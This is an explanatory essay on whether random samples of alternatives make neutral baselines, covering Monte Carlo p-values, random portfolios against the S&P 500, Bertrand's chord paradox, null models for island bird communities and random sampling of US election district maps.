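# Can random samples of alternatives serve as neutral baselines?

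## What a sampled reference set is and what "neutral" can mean

When a choice has too many alternatives to list, people often judge it by comparing it with a random sample of them. Ecologists do this with the species that live together on an island, expert witnesses in US courts with election districts, and auditors of AI with language model prompts. A computer draws thousands of alternatives, and the analyst checks whether the choice resembles them or stands out. The method is attractive because nobody needs to know what the best alternative would look like.

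A stock market index such as the S&P 500 weights each company by its total market value, so a few giants make up much of it. To test whether this is a good way to build an index, Andrew Clare, Nick Motson and Stephen Thomas, of Cass Business School in London, had a computer build others at random. The program picked one of 1,000 companies, gave it 0.1 per cent of the portfolio, and repeated this 1,000 times, so a company could be picked more than once. As Girard recounts in *Monkey business*, it made ten million of these portfolios, which the team called monkeys, for each of the 43 years of the study, and nearly every one beat the index weighted by market value. Cass Business School's *was 2016 really the year of the monkey* (2017) puts the share at around 99 per cent for 1968 to 2011, with returns adjusted for risk, and at 88 per cent of one billion monkeys for 2016 alone. The team concluded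 that bad design, not bad luck, explained the index's results over the 43 years.

Whether that verdict follows depends on what the monkeys are a sample of. The *space* is all the alternatives that could have occurred or been chosen. Here it is every way to split 1,000 slices of 0.1 per cent among 1,000 companies, or roughly 10^600 portfolios. The *reference distribution* is the probability with which each alternative should enter the comparison. The *sampler* is the algorithm that draws the alternatives, and those it returns make up the *reference set*. The distribution and the sampler have separate names because a sampler can fail to deliver the distribution its designer intended. The *statistic* is the number the analyst computes for the tested item and for every member of the reference set, in this case the risk-adjusted return. An *outlier* is an item whose statistic is more extreme than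 nearly all of the reference set.

### The Monte Carlo p-value

Suppose an analyst draws n alternatives and finds that b of them have a statistic at least as extreme as the tested item's. The Monte Carlo p-value is

p = (1 + b) / (1 + n).

With 999 draws, of which 19 are at least as extreme, p is 20/1,000, or 0.02.

The formula rests on an argument about ranks. The null hypothesis (the assumption being tested) is that the tested item was drawn from the reference distribution in the same way as the sampled ones. If so, the 1,000 items, 999 sampled and one tested, are *exchangeable*, meaning that swapping their labels would not change their joint probabilities. The tested item is then equally likely to hold any of the 1,000 ranks, so it has a 20 in 1,000 chance of landing in the top 20. Howes (2023), in *Markov chain Monte Carlo Significance tests*, proves the general result that if the tested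 item and the samples are exchangeable under the null hypothesis, the chance of getting a p-value of α or less is at most α, for every α.

Many published analyses leave out the two added ones. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain why this is a mistake. The fraction b/n is a good estimate of the share of the distribution at least as extreme as the tested item, but it can equal zero, and does so too often. In their example, 30,000 genes are each tested against 1,000 random relabellings of the data. Even if no gene has any effect, about 30 will have a "p-value" of exactly zero, and these will survive every correction for multiple testing, since zero times anything is zero.

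Independent draws from the reference distribution are enough to guarantee exchangeability, as Barber and Ramdas (2026) note in *Monte Carlo testing*. But in a large space with complicated rules, there may be no known way to make independent draws. The usual alternative is a Markov chain, which starts at the tested item and repeatedly makes small random changes. Many programs that draw election districts work this way. If the chain has not run for long enough, its output still resembles the starting point and exchangeability fails. Howes mentions natural cases where the chance of a p-value below α is on the order of the square root of α, so a nominal false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 is really about 1 in 100.

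Julian Besag and Peter Clifford found a repair in 1989. They run the chain backwards from the tested item to a hidden "hub", then forwards from the hub once for every sample, so the tested item is related to the hub in the same way as each sample. The p-value is then valid however badly the chain mixes. But Barber and Ramdas show that with a slow chain it may depend heavily on which hub came up, and drawing more samples from that hub doesn't fix this. They also prove a result about the naive method, for chains that behave the same run forwards and backwards. If the number of steps per sample is even, the false-alarm rate is at most double the nominal one, but there is no such guarantee if the number is odd.

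A small p-value counts against the null hypothesis, so it matters whether anybody believed that hypothesis in the first place. Showing that the S&P 500 is an outlier among the monkeys rejects the hypothesis that its compilers chose at random, which nobody believed. Motson himself told Girard that the monkeys could almost never hit on the real index's weights by chance, and that the team knew this beforehand. The interesting finding is that the index did *worse*, and how to interpret it depends on whether monkeys are a sensible standard.

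### How precise a sample is

A reference set also gives estimates of shares: what fraction of alternatives lose money, break a rule, beat the index. If the draws are independent and a fraction p of the distribution has the property, the number of draws with the property follows a binomial distribution, and the estimated share has the standard error

sqrt(p(1 − p)/n).

For n = 1,000 and p = 0.1 this is sqrt(0.09/1,000), about 0.0095, or just under one percentage point. The formula does not include the size of the space, so a thousand independent draws estimate a 10 per cent share equally well in a space of a million portfolios and in one of 10^600. This is the main reason sampling works for problems where listing every portfolio is infeasible.

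Independence carries a lot of weight here. Suppose the 1,000 draws really arrive as ten batches of 100 near-identical copies, which is roughly what a sluggish Markov chain produces. The analyst then has ten draws and not a thousand, and the standard error is 0.095, ten times as large. Small shares are a separate difficulty. If the true share is 1 in 10,000, the standard error from 1,000 draws is about three times the share itself, and if the property never turns up, plugging the estimate of zero into the formula gives an error of zero, which is absurd. (Statisticians then turn to exact confidence intervals, or to bounds made for the case of zero failures.)

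### Typical, best, or safe

A sample can help determine whether an item is typical, whether a better item exists, and how often some failure occurs. It is not equally useful for all three questions, and it is easy to mistake a good answer to one for an answer to another.

A p-value tests whether an observed result is typical of the reference set. Knicker, Bouchaud and Benzaquen (2026), in *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?*, asked whether the portfolios of 8,249 venture capital investors differ from what luck would produce. For every deal in a portfolio they drew a random deal from the same year, industry and region, and they repeated this 1,000 times per investor. Their statistic was the average growth in the money that a start-up raised from one funding round to the next (they had no data on returns). Big successes were no more common in the real portfolios than in the random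 ones. Total failures were about 2 per cent rarer, but they are wary of even that difference, because a firm that raises no further money may have died or may not need any. They also compared the best investors with the best of an equally large group of random ones, which is the right comparison because the luckiest of thousands of random investors would also look skilled. The best real investors did no better than the best random ones.

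None of this bears on whether better portfolios existed, which they obviously did, since anyone could assemble one afterwards from the winners. Where the answer is less obvious, random sampling is a weak way to find out. If one alternative in a million is better than the tested item, 1,000 independent draws have about a 0.1 per cent chance of including one. Finding a better alternative proves that one exists, but failing to find one in a random sample proves very little, and a directed search that improves a candidate step by step may still succeed. The best alternative in a large space will usually be an outlier on the statistic that makes it best, so being an outlier is not enough to make an item suspect.

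The sampled share, with its standard error, is the right estimate of how often a failure occurs, but only under the distribution that produced the draws. For example, the fraction of randomly chosen "monkey" portfolios that lose money in a bad year applies only to portfolios chosen that way. Real savers hold far more of the largest companies, so their losses could be more or less common.

### Neutral in which sense?

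People who call a random reference set neutral may mean that the sampler does not use some forbidden attribute, as when a program draws districts without looking at voting records. They may mean that it favours no alternative over any other. Or they may mean that the standard is fair, so that someone whose choice lands far outside the sample should have to justify it. The example of the monkeys shows how much these claims can differ.

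The Cass program picked companies without using any data on their size, price or prospects. But a portfolio chosen without regard to size still has a size profile, and compared with the market, this one holds very little of the largest companies and a great deal of the small ones. Bachelard, Chalkis and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control in Performance Analysis and Empirical Asset Pricing*, point out that equal weighting amounts to a bet on known sources of return, chiefly small size, even though it looks naive to someone choosing a portfolio because it expresses no opinion about any company. Earlier work that they cite traced the success of random strategies to tilts towards small and cheap companies.

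The monkeys' ten million random portfolios are also very similar to one another. Bachelard and colleagues show that the expected squared distance of such a portfolio from the equally weighted one is (n² − n)/n³, where n is here the number of companies. For 1,000 companies that is just under 0.001, while a portfolio with everything in one company has a squared distance of almost 1. So nearly all of the monkeys' portfolios are small variations on equal weighting, tested on the same 43 years of market history. The 99 per cent result is therefore little more than a single observation that equal weighting beat market weighting over that period, which makes it weaker evidence of bad design than the sample size suggests.

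The sampler favours some portfolios over others, even though every company has the same chance at every pick. A portfolio with exactly one slice of each company can come about in 1,000! different orders, and a portfolio with all the slices in one given company in only one order, so the even portfolio is about 10^2567 times as likely. One could instead give every portfolio the same probability. That would be a different reference distribution, and one could say with equal justification that it favours no alternative.

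### Bertrand's chords

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand made the general difficulty famous in the late 1880s. He asked how likely a random chord of a circle (a straight line joining two points on the circle) is to be longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. If the radius is 1, the chord is longer than the side exactly when it passes within 1/2 of the centre, so the probability depends only on how the chord's distance from the centre is distributed.

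One way to draw the chord is to pick two endpoints at random on the circle. If the triangle is turned so that one corner is at the first endpoint, the chord is long when the second endpoint falls on the opposite third of the circle, so the answer is 1/3. Another way is to pick a random direction and then a distance from the centre, evenly between 0 and 1, which gives 1/2. A third way is to pick the chord's midpoint evenly over the disc. The chord is long if the midpoint falls in an inner disc of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area, so the answer is 1/4.

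The disagreement carries straight over to p-values. Let the tested item be a chord that passes 0.05 from the centre, let the statistic be its length, and let the reference set be very large:

| How the sampler draws a chord | Share longer than the triangle's side | p-value of the tested chord |
|---|---|---|
| Two even endpoints | 1/3 | 0.032 |
| Even distance from the centre | 1/2 | 0.050 |
| Even midpoint over the disc | 1/4 | 0.0025 |

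At a threshold of 1 per cent, the chord is an outlier under the midpoint method but not under the other two. More draws would not resolve the disagreement, because each method would only estimate its own value more precisely.

Bertrand's paradox remains even when the list of chords is finite and every chord on it has an equal chance of being drawn. *A Discretization of Bertrand's Paradox* (Churchill and Williams, 2026) shows this with two lists. The first contains every chord that joins two points in a set spaced evenly around the circle. With 100 points there are 4,950 chords, of which 1,650, exactly a third, are long. The second contains chords whose midpoints lie at even steps along evenly spaced radii. With 100 radii and 99 midpoints on each, 4,900 of 9,900 chords are long, or 49.5 per cent. Both lists look the same from every listed direction, but the proportions differ because the lists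 contain different chords.

Bertrand was attacking the *principle of indifference*, the rule that we should treat possibilities as equally probable when we have no reason to prefer one to another. Shackel, in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, holds that the paradox still refutes the principle in its general form. The physicist E. T. Jaynes had tried to rescue it by extending indifference to everything the problem leaves unspecified, but *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups* (2015) argues that the outcome of his method also depends on how one selects the chords. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) takes a more relaxed view, on which indifference narrows the options but need not leave just one. For the chord problem, the book requires only that rotating the circle make no difference, and it proves that any answer from 0 to 1 is compatible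 with that requirement.

One serious attempt to get a unique answer averages over all the ways of throwing a chord. Sassoli de Bianchi (2026) defends it against Shackel's objections in *Invariant universal averages and Bertrand's paradox*. The averaging gives a single result only after someone has said what is being thrown: 1/2 for a stick tossed onto the circle, 1/3 for two pebbles that land on its edge, and 1/4 for one pebble that lands inside. He also proves that no probability distribution can stay the same under both the reshuffling of equal intervals and arbitrary changes to their lengths, and he concedes that the notion of "equal" has to come from the physical set-up. He and Shackel therefore nearly agree on the point that matters for samplers, which is that "favour nothing" is an incomplete instruction until someone supplies a measure of evenness, and indifference cannot supply it.

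### Who chooses the standard

Sometimes a physical process determines the reference distribution. If sticks are actually falling on circles, for example, the way they fall settles which distribution to use. No comparable process generates portfolios, so choosing their reference distribution is partly a choice about what deserves credit. Knicker and colleagues matched their random deals on year, industry and region, so an investor who moved early into a booming industry gets credit only for picking well within it, not for the move. They also acknowledge that their benchmark lets every investor draw from the same pool of deals, although real investors differ in reputation and connections. Both decisions are defensible, but they are the researchers' choices rather than results of random sampling.

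Bachelard and colleagues ran the experiment needed to follow up the Cass result, using S&P 500 companies from 2000 to 2022. They first centred random portfolios on equal weights, and most of these beat the market-weighted index. So did portfolios weighted by how often a given letter occurs in company names, for all 26 letters; the portfolio for Z beat the index by 6.2 per cent a year. When they centred the random portfolios on market weights instead, the peak of the distribution moved close to the index, and the equally weighted portfolio stood apart. They add that they could have produced any result they liked in a significance test by widening or narrowing the spread of the weights. They still recommend random portfolios for describing the range of results that simple strategies produce, but not for testing whether a manager has skill.

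## The dispute over random communities of island species

Unlike share portfolios, communities of island species arise partly by chance. Birds and seeds arrive by accident, on winds and currents, and small populations die out, so a random sample can be modelled on a real process. But nobody can observe which communities would have formed if the species had not competed.

The ecologist Jared Diamond argued in 1975 that competition largely decides which birds live together. According to Collins and colleagues (2011), he derived a set of "assembly rules" from records of 147 species of land birds on 50 islands of the Bismarck Archipelago, near New Guinea. The fifth rule, which has had the most attention, begins "Some pairs of species never coexist". The Bismarck black myzomela and the black sunbird are such a pair. Of 41 surveyed islands, the myzomela lived on 23 and the sunbird on 14, and no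 island had both. Diamond compared this pattern to a checkerboard. The two birds are about the same size and both have curved bills, so it was natural to think that each keeps the other out.

If the sunbird's 14 islands were a random choice from the 41, the chance of it missing all 23 of the myzomela's islands would be about 1 in 11.5 million. There are 10,731 possible pairs among 147 species, so picking out the most striking pair can't explain odds that low. But the calculation assumes that a sunbird is as likely to settle on a coral islet as on a large mountainous island. If one species does well only on small islands and the other only on large ones, they will never share an island, whether they compete or not.

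Edward Connor and Daniel Simberloff replied in 1979, in *The assembly of species communities: chance or competition?* They argued that most of Diamond's rules were tautologies, and that the checkerboards meant little until someone worked out how many would occur without competition. They used a computer to make random versions of the species lists of several archipelagos. (The Bismarck records that Collins and colleagues later used became available only in 2001.) The real archipelagos had about as many mutually exclusive pairs as the random ones, and Connor and Simberloff concluded that nobody could infer assembly rules from such patterns. Their method is an example of a *null model*, a random process that leaves out the effect being tested and so shows what would appear without it.

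### Shuffling with fixed totals

The data form a table with a row for each species and a column for each island. A cell holds 1 if the species lives on the island and 0 if not. The row totals give the number of islands each species occupies, and the column totals give the number of species on each island. Connor and Simberloff's random tables had the same row and column totals as the real one.

The standard way to make such tables today is the swap method. The program starts from the real table, picks two rows and two columns at random, and looks at the four cells where they cross. If these are 1 0 over 0 1, it changes them to 0 1 over 1 0, or the reverse. Otherwise it leaves the table unchanged. It repeats this many thousands of times. Each swap exchanges two species between two islands, so the row and column totals stay the same.

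A swap and its reversal are equally likely because both require picking the same two rows and two columns. A series of swaps can also turn any table into any other with the same totals. In the long run, the program therefore visits all these tables equally often, a result that *The Snake Algorithm* (Nie, Wang and Zhang, 2026) credits to a 1998 proof. Failed attempts have to count as steps, with the unchanged table recorded again, or tables that offer many possible swaps would come up too often.

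Take three species and three islands, with every total equal to 1. One swap, in the first two rows and columns, looks like this:

```
1 0 0        0 1 0
0 1 0   ->   1 0 0
0 0 1        0 0 1
```

The table on the left can be written as 123, because the first species lives on island 1, the second on island 2 and the third on island 3. The table on the right is then 213. The six possible arrangements are 123, 132, 213, 231, 312 and 321. A program can pick two rows in three ways and two columns in three ways, so there are nine possible blocks. In each arrangement, exactly three of the nine allow a swap. From 123, the program therefore moves to 213, 132 or 321 with probability 1/9 each and stays at 123 with probability 2/3. A second swap can take it to 231 or 312.

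To compare the real table with the random ones, ecologists often use the checkerboard score, or *C score*. If two species occupy S₁ and S₂ islands and share Q of them, the score for the pair is

(S₁ − Q)(S₂ − Q),

and the C score of the table is the average over all pairs. Species on three and four islands that share one island score 2 × 3 = 6. A high average means that species tend to live apart. In the 3 x 3 example every pair scores 1 × 1 = 1 in all six arrangements, so the real table always ties with the random ones and the Monte Carlo p-value is 1, whatever put the species on separate islands.

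### The Narcissus effect

The problem gets worse in bigger tables. Suppose that ten species compete so fiercely that each ends up alone on one of ten islands. Every table with the same totals also has one species per island, so the p-value is again 1 and the test detects no competition. If the program had instead placed each species on an island at random, independently of the others, all ten would have landed on separate islands with probability 10!/10^10, or about 1 in 2,800.

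Robert Colwell and David Winkler named this the *Narcissus effect* in 1984. If competition has already shaped the data from which an ecologist builds the random tables, it shapes the tables too, and the real community is compared with its own reflection. Competition can affect the totals. If a rival drives a bird from twelve islands down to four, the program gives that bird four islands in every random table. Competition can also affect the list of species. A bird that its competitors wiped out across the whole archipelago has no row in the table, and shuffling cannot restore it. In a passage that McClain (2007) quotes, Colwell and Winkler add that the null hypothesis in such work is always that the data match "patterns generated by a particular model of the world", never randomness as such.

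Connor and Simberloff still had a good reason for fixing the totals. Large islands have more habitats than small ones, and some birds cross water more readily than others. Ulrich and Gotelli (2012) describe field biologists' intuition that such differences may have nothing to do with interactions between species. If a null model ignores these differences, nearly every archipelago will appear to have "structure", often because of geography. Connor and Simberloff's claim was also easier to defend than Diamond's. Diamond had offered the checkerboards as evidence of competition, but if a process without competition produces as many of them, they are poor evidence, even if the birds do compete.

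The trouble is that a row total mixes the two kinds of cause, and the table alone doesn't reveal the proportions. Fixing the totals risks hiding competition, while freeing them risks mistaking geography for it. (Analysts of election maps face a similar choice when they decide whether random maps should preserve the cores of old districts.)

### Trying the null models on artificial data

By the late 1990s ecologists had many shuffles and several statistics to choose from. Gotelli (2000), in *Null Model Analysis of Species Co-occurrence Patterns*, compared them on artificial tables. A shuffle can hold the species totals fixed, use them only as probabilities, so that widespread species merely tend to stay widespread, or ignore them and give every species the same chance. It can treat the island totals in the same three ways, which makes nine shuffles. Gotelli combined these with four statistics: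 the C score, the number of perfectly exclusive pairs, the number of distinct combinations of species, and the *variance ratio*, which measures how much the number of species varies between islands.

For false alarms he needed tables without competition. He built them from the totals of a real table of 17 finch species on 19 West Indian islands, using four recipes. One scattered all 55 occurrences over the table at random. The other three kept each species' number of islands and placed it on islands at random, with equal chances, with chances proportional to the islands' species counts, or with chances proportional to the logarithm of their areas. He made 100 tables by each recipe for every combination of shuffle and statistic, and compared each table with 1,000 shuffled versions. Since he counted results in the extreme 5 per cent at either end, a sound test should reject about 10 per cent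 of the tables. These are the shares that the C score rejected:

| | Islands equally likely | Islands in proportion | Island totals fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Species equally likely** | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| **Species in proportion** | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| **Species totals fixed** | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.10 |

Whether the species totals are fixed matters much more than how the islands are treated. The pattern is similar for the number of exclusive pairs, while the variance ratio and the number of combinations produced fewer false alarms overall.

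To study how tests miss real patterns, Gotelli began with an artificial table of 20 species and 20 sites in which 100 of the 190 species pairs never shared a site. He then gradually added noise by exchanging randomly chosen cells within each row, to see when each test stopped detecting the pattern. The number of exclusive pairs and the number of combinations often failed almost at once, since a single stray bird can end a pair's perfect exclusion. The C score with species and site totals both fixed detected the pattern until about half the cells had changed and then stopped, as a good test should. He recommended this test for island lists. For standardised samples from uniform habitat, such as insect traps in a field, he preferred to fix the species totals and treat all sites as equal.

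Gotelli's noise test answers only part of the charge of circularity. He took it as an answer because a test with fixed totals had still detected a planted pattern. But he had planted the pattern in the arrangement of the species, and exchanging cells within a row never changes how many sites a species occupies. The noise test therefore did not address the Narcissus effect, in which competition has already affected the totals. Gotelli accepts that this may happen, and for competition that limits how many species an island can hold, he suggests using the variance ratio without fixing the island totals.

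For the real finches, the choice of random tables reverses the result. Their C score is 3.79. With both totals fixed, the random tables average 2.75, and the finches come out as significantly segregated (p < 0.001). With everything equally likely, the random tables average 7.21, and the finches seem to share islands far more than chance would predict. The choice of statistic also matters. Even with both totals fixed, the finches have 91 exclusive pairs against an expected 89.3, which is unremarkable. Gotelli advises ecologists to run several null models and see which assumption changes the result, although he concedes that this could tempt them to pick the model that gives the answer they prefer.

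### What counts as a false alarm

Molina and Stone (2019), in *Difficulties in benchmarking ecological null models*, object to the whole procedure. A false alarm means rejecting a true null hypothesis. If a table comes from some other random process, the null hypothesis is false, and rejecting the table is correct. They also argue that such a benchmark favours whichever shuffle most resembles the method used to generate the test tables.

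Gotelli's own results support them. His first recipe is identical to the shuffle in the top left corner of the table above, so that shuffle should reject only about 10 per cent of the tables made that way. Since it averaged 76 per cent over all four recipes, it must have rejected about 98 per cent of the tables from the other three. Those three recipes keep the species totals fixed, as do the three shuffles that did best. The benchmark still shows that the shuffles disagree, mainly because they treat species totals differently, but it can't show that fixing the totals is right for real birds, because Gotelli had already assumed this in three of his four recipes.

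Molina and Stone would have ecologists choose a null model mainly on biological grounds, for example by asking whether some sites really are easier to colonise. This is sensible advice, but the model still needs trials on artificial data. Researchers can test a baseline on data with a known right answer if they can say what the data would look like without the effect. Geneticists are better placed to do this than ecologists. *Are you with me?* (2025) applies co-occurrence tests from ecology to inversions, which are reversed stretches of chromosome, in the yellow monkeyflower. Mendel's laws specify what happens if two inversions pass to offspring independently, and the p-values from data simulated that way were evenly spread, as they should be. When the simulation made plants with two copies of both inversions less likely to survive, the p-values shifted towards zero.

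Ecologists have no equivalent of Mendel's laws for an archipelago, so they have to vary their assumptions. For example, to test for the Narcissus effect, they could simulate colonisation with competition strong enough to shrink the species' ranges, and see how often each shuffle fails to detect the competition. Gotelli avoided explicit simulations of competition because the results would depend on the model chosen, but the results of his false-alarm tests also depend on the model chosen.

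### The recommendations since then

Researchers still widely follow Gotelli's advice. *Guild Structure in Coral Reef Fishes Does Not Conform to Competitive Exclusion–Based Assembly Rules* (2026) uses the C score with 10,000 random tables that keep both totals fixed. *Co-infection and interaction of enteric pathogens in acute diarrhea among children* (2025) applies his advice for samples to four gut pathogens in 507 patients, keeping each pathogen's total fixed and treating all patients as equally likely to carry it. But Strona and colleagues (2018) note that the shuffle with both totals fixed, the most popular one, is fairly resistant to false alarms but the most likely to miss real patterns. Its negative results, like the one in the reef study's title, are therefore weaker evidence than its positive ones.

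*How null-model constraints affect statistical validation in projected bipartite networks* (2026) compares two ways of fixing the totals when looking for pairs that occur together unusually often. One uses random tables that match the totals exactly, and the other uses a model that matches them only on average. In three datasets, the looser model flagged only 43 to 69 per cent of the pairs that the exact one flagged, and no others. Because the comparison treats the exact version as the standard, these figures measure how far the two baselines agree and give little evidence about which is correct.

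The swap method can be slow to produce independent tables. Gotelli made 1,000 swaps and then kept the table after every further swap, so consecutive tables in his reference set differed in only four cells, and the set held as much information as a far smaller number of independent draws. Nie and colleagues calculate that a 100 x 100 table with all totals equal to 1 needs about 1.15 million steps to lose the influence of its starting point, and a 1,000 x 1,000 table more than 1.7 billion, though the finch table is far smaller. Their own algorithm traces a longer loop of alternating ones and zeros and flips the whole loop at once, which preserves the totals and never fails. This speeds up the sampling, but the user still has to decide whether to fix the totals.

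The two sides still disagreed about Diamond's birds after the data became available. *Pairwise co-existence of Bismarck and Solomon landbird species* reports that species of the same genus, the most likely competitors, avoid each other unusually often compared with unrelated species, and that pairs that do so in one archipelago generally do so in the other. Connor and colleagues (2013) studied the Bismarcks, the Solomons and Vanuatu and found the distributions of related and unrelated pairs consistent with a common set of causes. Comparing related with unrelated pairs tests Diamond's idea better than counting checkerboards does, because a fault in the null model that affects all pairs equally would largely cancel out. The comparison isn't conclusive, however, since closely related species may occupy different islands simply because they evolved there.

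## How random district maps are drawn and what the method decides

Every ten years, after the census, US states redraw the districts that elect members of Congress and state legislatures. Whoever draws the lines can favour a party, which is called *gerrymandering*, for example by packing the other party's voters into a few districts that their party wins by huge margins. Election results alone don't show whether this has happened. A party with 40 per cent of the vote may win few seats because of the lines or because of where its supporters live. The random maps used for comparison keep every voter in place and change only the lines, so geography affects them and the real map alike.

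Random district maps are a null model in the ecologists' sense, since the computer draws lines without partisan intent. Ecologists know what their program samples, because swapping visits every table with the same totals equally often. With district maps, however, it is hard to say which reference distribution is right, and often hard to sample from the one chosen.

### Too many maps to list

Programs that draw district maps represent a state as a graph, with one node for each precinct or census block and an edge between any two that share a border. A map assigns every node to a district. Districts must have roughly equal populations, and each must nearly always be in one piece. Most states also require districts to be compact, though few define "compact".

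Take an n x n grid with one voter in each square, and cut it into n connected districts of n squares each. The number of ways to do this grows very fast:

| Grid | Possible maps |
|---|---|
| 3 x 3 | 10 |
| 4 x 4 | 117 |
| 5 x 5 | 4,006 |
| 6 x 6 | 451,206 |
| 7 x 7 | 158,753,814 |
| 8 x 8 | 187,497,290,034 |
| 9 x 9 | 706,152,947,468,301 |

A computer that checked a billion maps a second would take about three minutes to check every map of the 8 x 8 grid and about eight days for the 9 x 9 grid. Most states have 5,000 to 10,000 precincts, according to *Recombination* (DeFord, Duchin and Solomon, 2019). *Recombination* also cites a count for Minnesota, where each state Senate district must consist of two House districts. Even with every House district fixed, there are more than 6 x 10^18 ways to pair them.

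An analyst who can't list the maps might hope to draw them with equal probability. Najt, DeFord and Solomon (2019), in *Complexity and Geometry of Sampling Connected Graph Partitions*, proved that no efficient algorithm can do this for every graph, even approximately, unless RP = NP. (NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and RP is a class that fast randomised algorithms can solve. Nearly all computer scientists believe that the two differ.)

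The proof shows that a map sampler could be used to determine whether a network has a loop that visits every junction exactly once, a famously hard problem. The border between two districts is a loop, so a program that draws all two-district maps with equal probability also draws all loops with equal probability. The proof replaces each link of the network with a chain of d small detours, each with two possible routes. A loop of L links then becomes 2^(dL) loops, so each extra link multiplies the number by 2^d. If d is large enough, almost all loops in the altered network come from the longest ones in the original. The sampler would therefore almost certainly reveal a longest loop in the original network, and checking whether it visits every junction would solve the problem. Najt and colleagues show that sampling stays hard if the two districts must be equal in size.

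This is a worst-case result, and they warn that it doesn't prove that sampling evenly is always impossible. It relies on specially built graphs and on borders that wind through nearly every junction, whereas legislatures draw much shorter ones. They leave open whether sampling maps with borders of realistic length is also hard. *On the computational tractability of a geographic clustering problem arising in redistricting* (2020) notes that nobody had a provably near-uniform method for realistic maps, even though random maps already played an important part in court cases. *A Uniformly Random Solution to Algorithmic Redistricting* (2024) presents an algorithm that samples evenly from maps within limits on compactness and population, partly by discarding maps that break the strictest rules.

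An even sample of all connected maps would be a poor baseline anyway. There are vastly more ways to draw a long, winding border than a short one, so nearly all connected maps have districts with tendrils running through each other. No legislature would enact such a map, so comparing an enacted map with these would reveal very little about it.

### Recombination

Early samplers mostly used the *flip walk*, a Markov chain that moves one precinct at a time from its district to a neighbouring one. It mixes very slowly, as DeFord and colleagues show on a 100 x 100 grid with ten districts. They placed one party's voters, 40 per cent of the total, in a block along one side of the grid, then along an adjacent side. The two layouts differ only by a 90-degree rotation, so a well-mixed chain must produce the same seat results for both. But after a million steps from a map of vertical stripes, the flip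 walk nearly always gave the party four seats in one case and none in the other.

Their alternative, *recombination* or ReCom, redraws two whole districts at each step. It uses *spanning trees*. A spanning tree of a region is a set of edges that links all the region's nodes without forming a loop, so removing any one edge leaves exactly two connected pieces. A step goes as follows:

1. Pick a random edge that crosses a district border, and merge the two districts that it joins.
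2. Draw a random spanning tree of the merged region.
3. Look for edges whose removal would split the region into two parts of nearly equal population. If there are none, draw another tree.
4. Remove one of these edges at random. The two pieces are the new districts.

On the rotated problem, 10,000 steps gave three, four or five seats in both versions, with similar frequencies.

Recombination favours compact districts, although nothing in the four steps mentions shape. *Compactness statistics for spanning tree recombination* (2021) gives the reason. A tree that yields a particular split has to consist of one spanning tree for each new district plus a single edge between them. The number of such trees is therefore

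(trees of the first district) x (trees of the second district) x (edges between them).

Suppose a step merges two 2 x 2 squares into a 2 x 4 block. There are four ways to cut this block into two connected halves. A 2 x 2 square has four spanning trees, because removing any one of its four edges leaves a tree. Two edges join the squares, so 4 x 4 x 2 = 32 trees lead back to the same two squares. Cutting the block into two long strips gives 1 x 1 x 4 = 4 trees, and so does each of the two ways to cut it into a pair of L shapes. The block has 56 spanning trees, of which 12 have no edge whose removal leaves two equal halves. Of the remaining 44, 32 restore the squares, so the step restores them with probability 8/11 and produces each of the other three splits with probability 1/11.

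In large regions, recombination strongly favors tidy districts. DeFord and colleagues compared a tidy two-district map of a 50 x 50 grid with a winding one produced by a long flip walk. About 10^1210 spanning trees lead to the tidy map and about 10^282 to the winding one, so a recombination step is more than 10^900 times as likely to produce the tidy one.

Recombination tends to produce compact districts, which its developers regard as an advantage because the law prefers them. But with more than two districts, nobody has an exact description of the distribution that ordinary recombination settles into. Later versions are *reversible*, meaning that in the long run each move is as frequent as its opposite, and they can be set to sample from a stated distribution. *A Cycle Walk for Sampling Measures on Spanning Forests for Redistricting* (2025) describes one that tracks the trees as well as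 the districts. It is also uncertain whether recombination can reach every legal map. *Irreducibility of Recombination Markov Chains in the Triangular Lattice* (2023) points out that all the common versions allow the same moves, so if those moves cannot connect two legal maps, changing the probabilities of the moves won't help.

### Sequential Monte Carlo

McCartan and Imai (2020), in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Sampling Balanced and Compact Redistricting Plans*, build thousands of maps in parallel, each from scratch, instead of using chains. For each map, their program draws a spanning tree of the whole state and removes an edge that splits off one district of the right population. It then repeats these steps on the rest of the state until every district is drawn.

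On its own, this procedure would produce some maps too often and others too rarely. So after each round the program gives every unfinished map a weight. The more the procedure under-produces a kind of map, the larger the weight. The program then picks the starting points for the next round at random in proportion to these weights, copying some unfinished maps several times and dropping others.

Unlike ordinary recombination, the method has an explicit target. Leaving aside the legal limits on population and connectedness, which every map must meet, a map's probability is proportional to

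exp(−J) x τ^ρ.

Here τ is the product of the districts' spanning tree counts. The exponent ρ sets how strongly the sampler prefers compact maps, and J penalizes anything else the analyst wants to discourage, such as splitting counties. If J is zero, ρ = 0 makes every map equally likely, and ρ = 1 makes each map's probability proportional to τ.

McCartan and Imai tested the program on a map small enough that they could list every possibility, and it reproduced the target accurately. But the guarantee holds only as the number of maps goes to infinity, and if many finished maps descend from the same early copy, they share the districts drawn before the copying. *Parameter Effects in ReCom Ensembles* (Tapp, Proebsting and Ramsay, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Cannon, DeFord and Duchin that found reference sets in which a large portion of the maps shared a large portion of their districts. Like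 the output of a slow Markov chain, such a set holds less information than the same number of independent maps would.

McCartan and Imai also defend the formula on principle. Among all distributions over legal maps with a given average compactness and a given average penalty, it has the maximum *entropy*, which roughly means that it adds the least further information. This is a better justification than an appeal to indifference alone, but somebody still has to choose the averages. They acknowledge that choosing a particular distribution from this family is an important problem, but they do not address it.

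### Four squares or four strips

The 4 x 4 grid shows the effect of that choice. A district of four squares has four spanning trees if it is a 2 x 2 block and one if it is any other shape. A map of four blocks therefore has 4 x 4 x 4 x 4 = 256 combinations of trees, and a map of four straight strips has one. The map of blocks is 256 times as likely as the map of strips when ρ = 1, 16 times as likely when ρ = 0.5, and just as likely when ρ = 0.

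Sorting all 117 maps by their number of 2 x 2 blocks gives the following shares (no map has exactly three):

| 2 x 2 blocks | Maps | Tree weight of each | Uniform share | Tree-weighted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78 | 1 | 66.7% | 11.9% |
| 1 | 24 | 4 | 20.5% | 14.7% |
| 2 | 14 | 16 | 12.0% | 34.3% |
| 4 | 1 | 256 | 0.9% | 39.1% |

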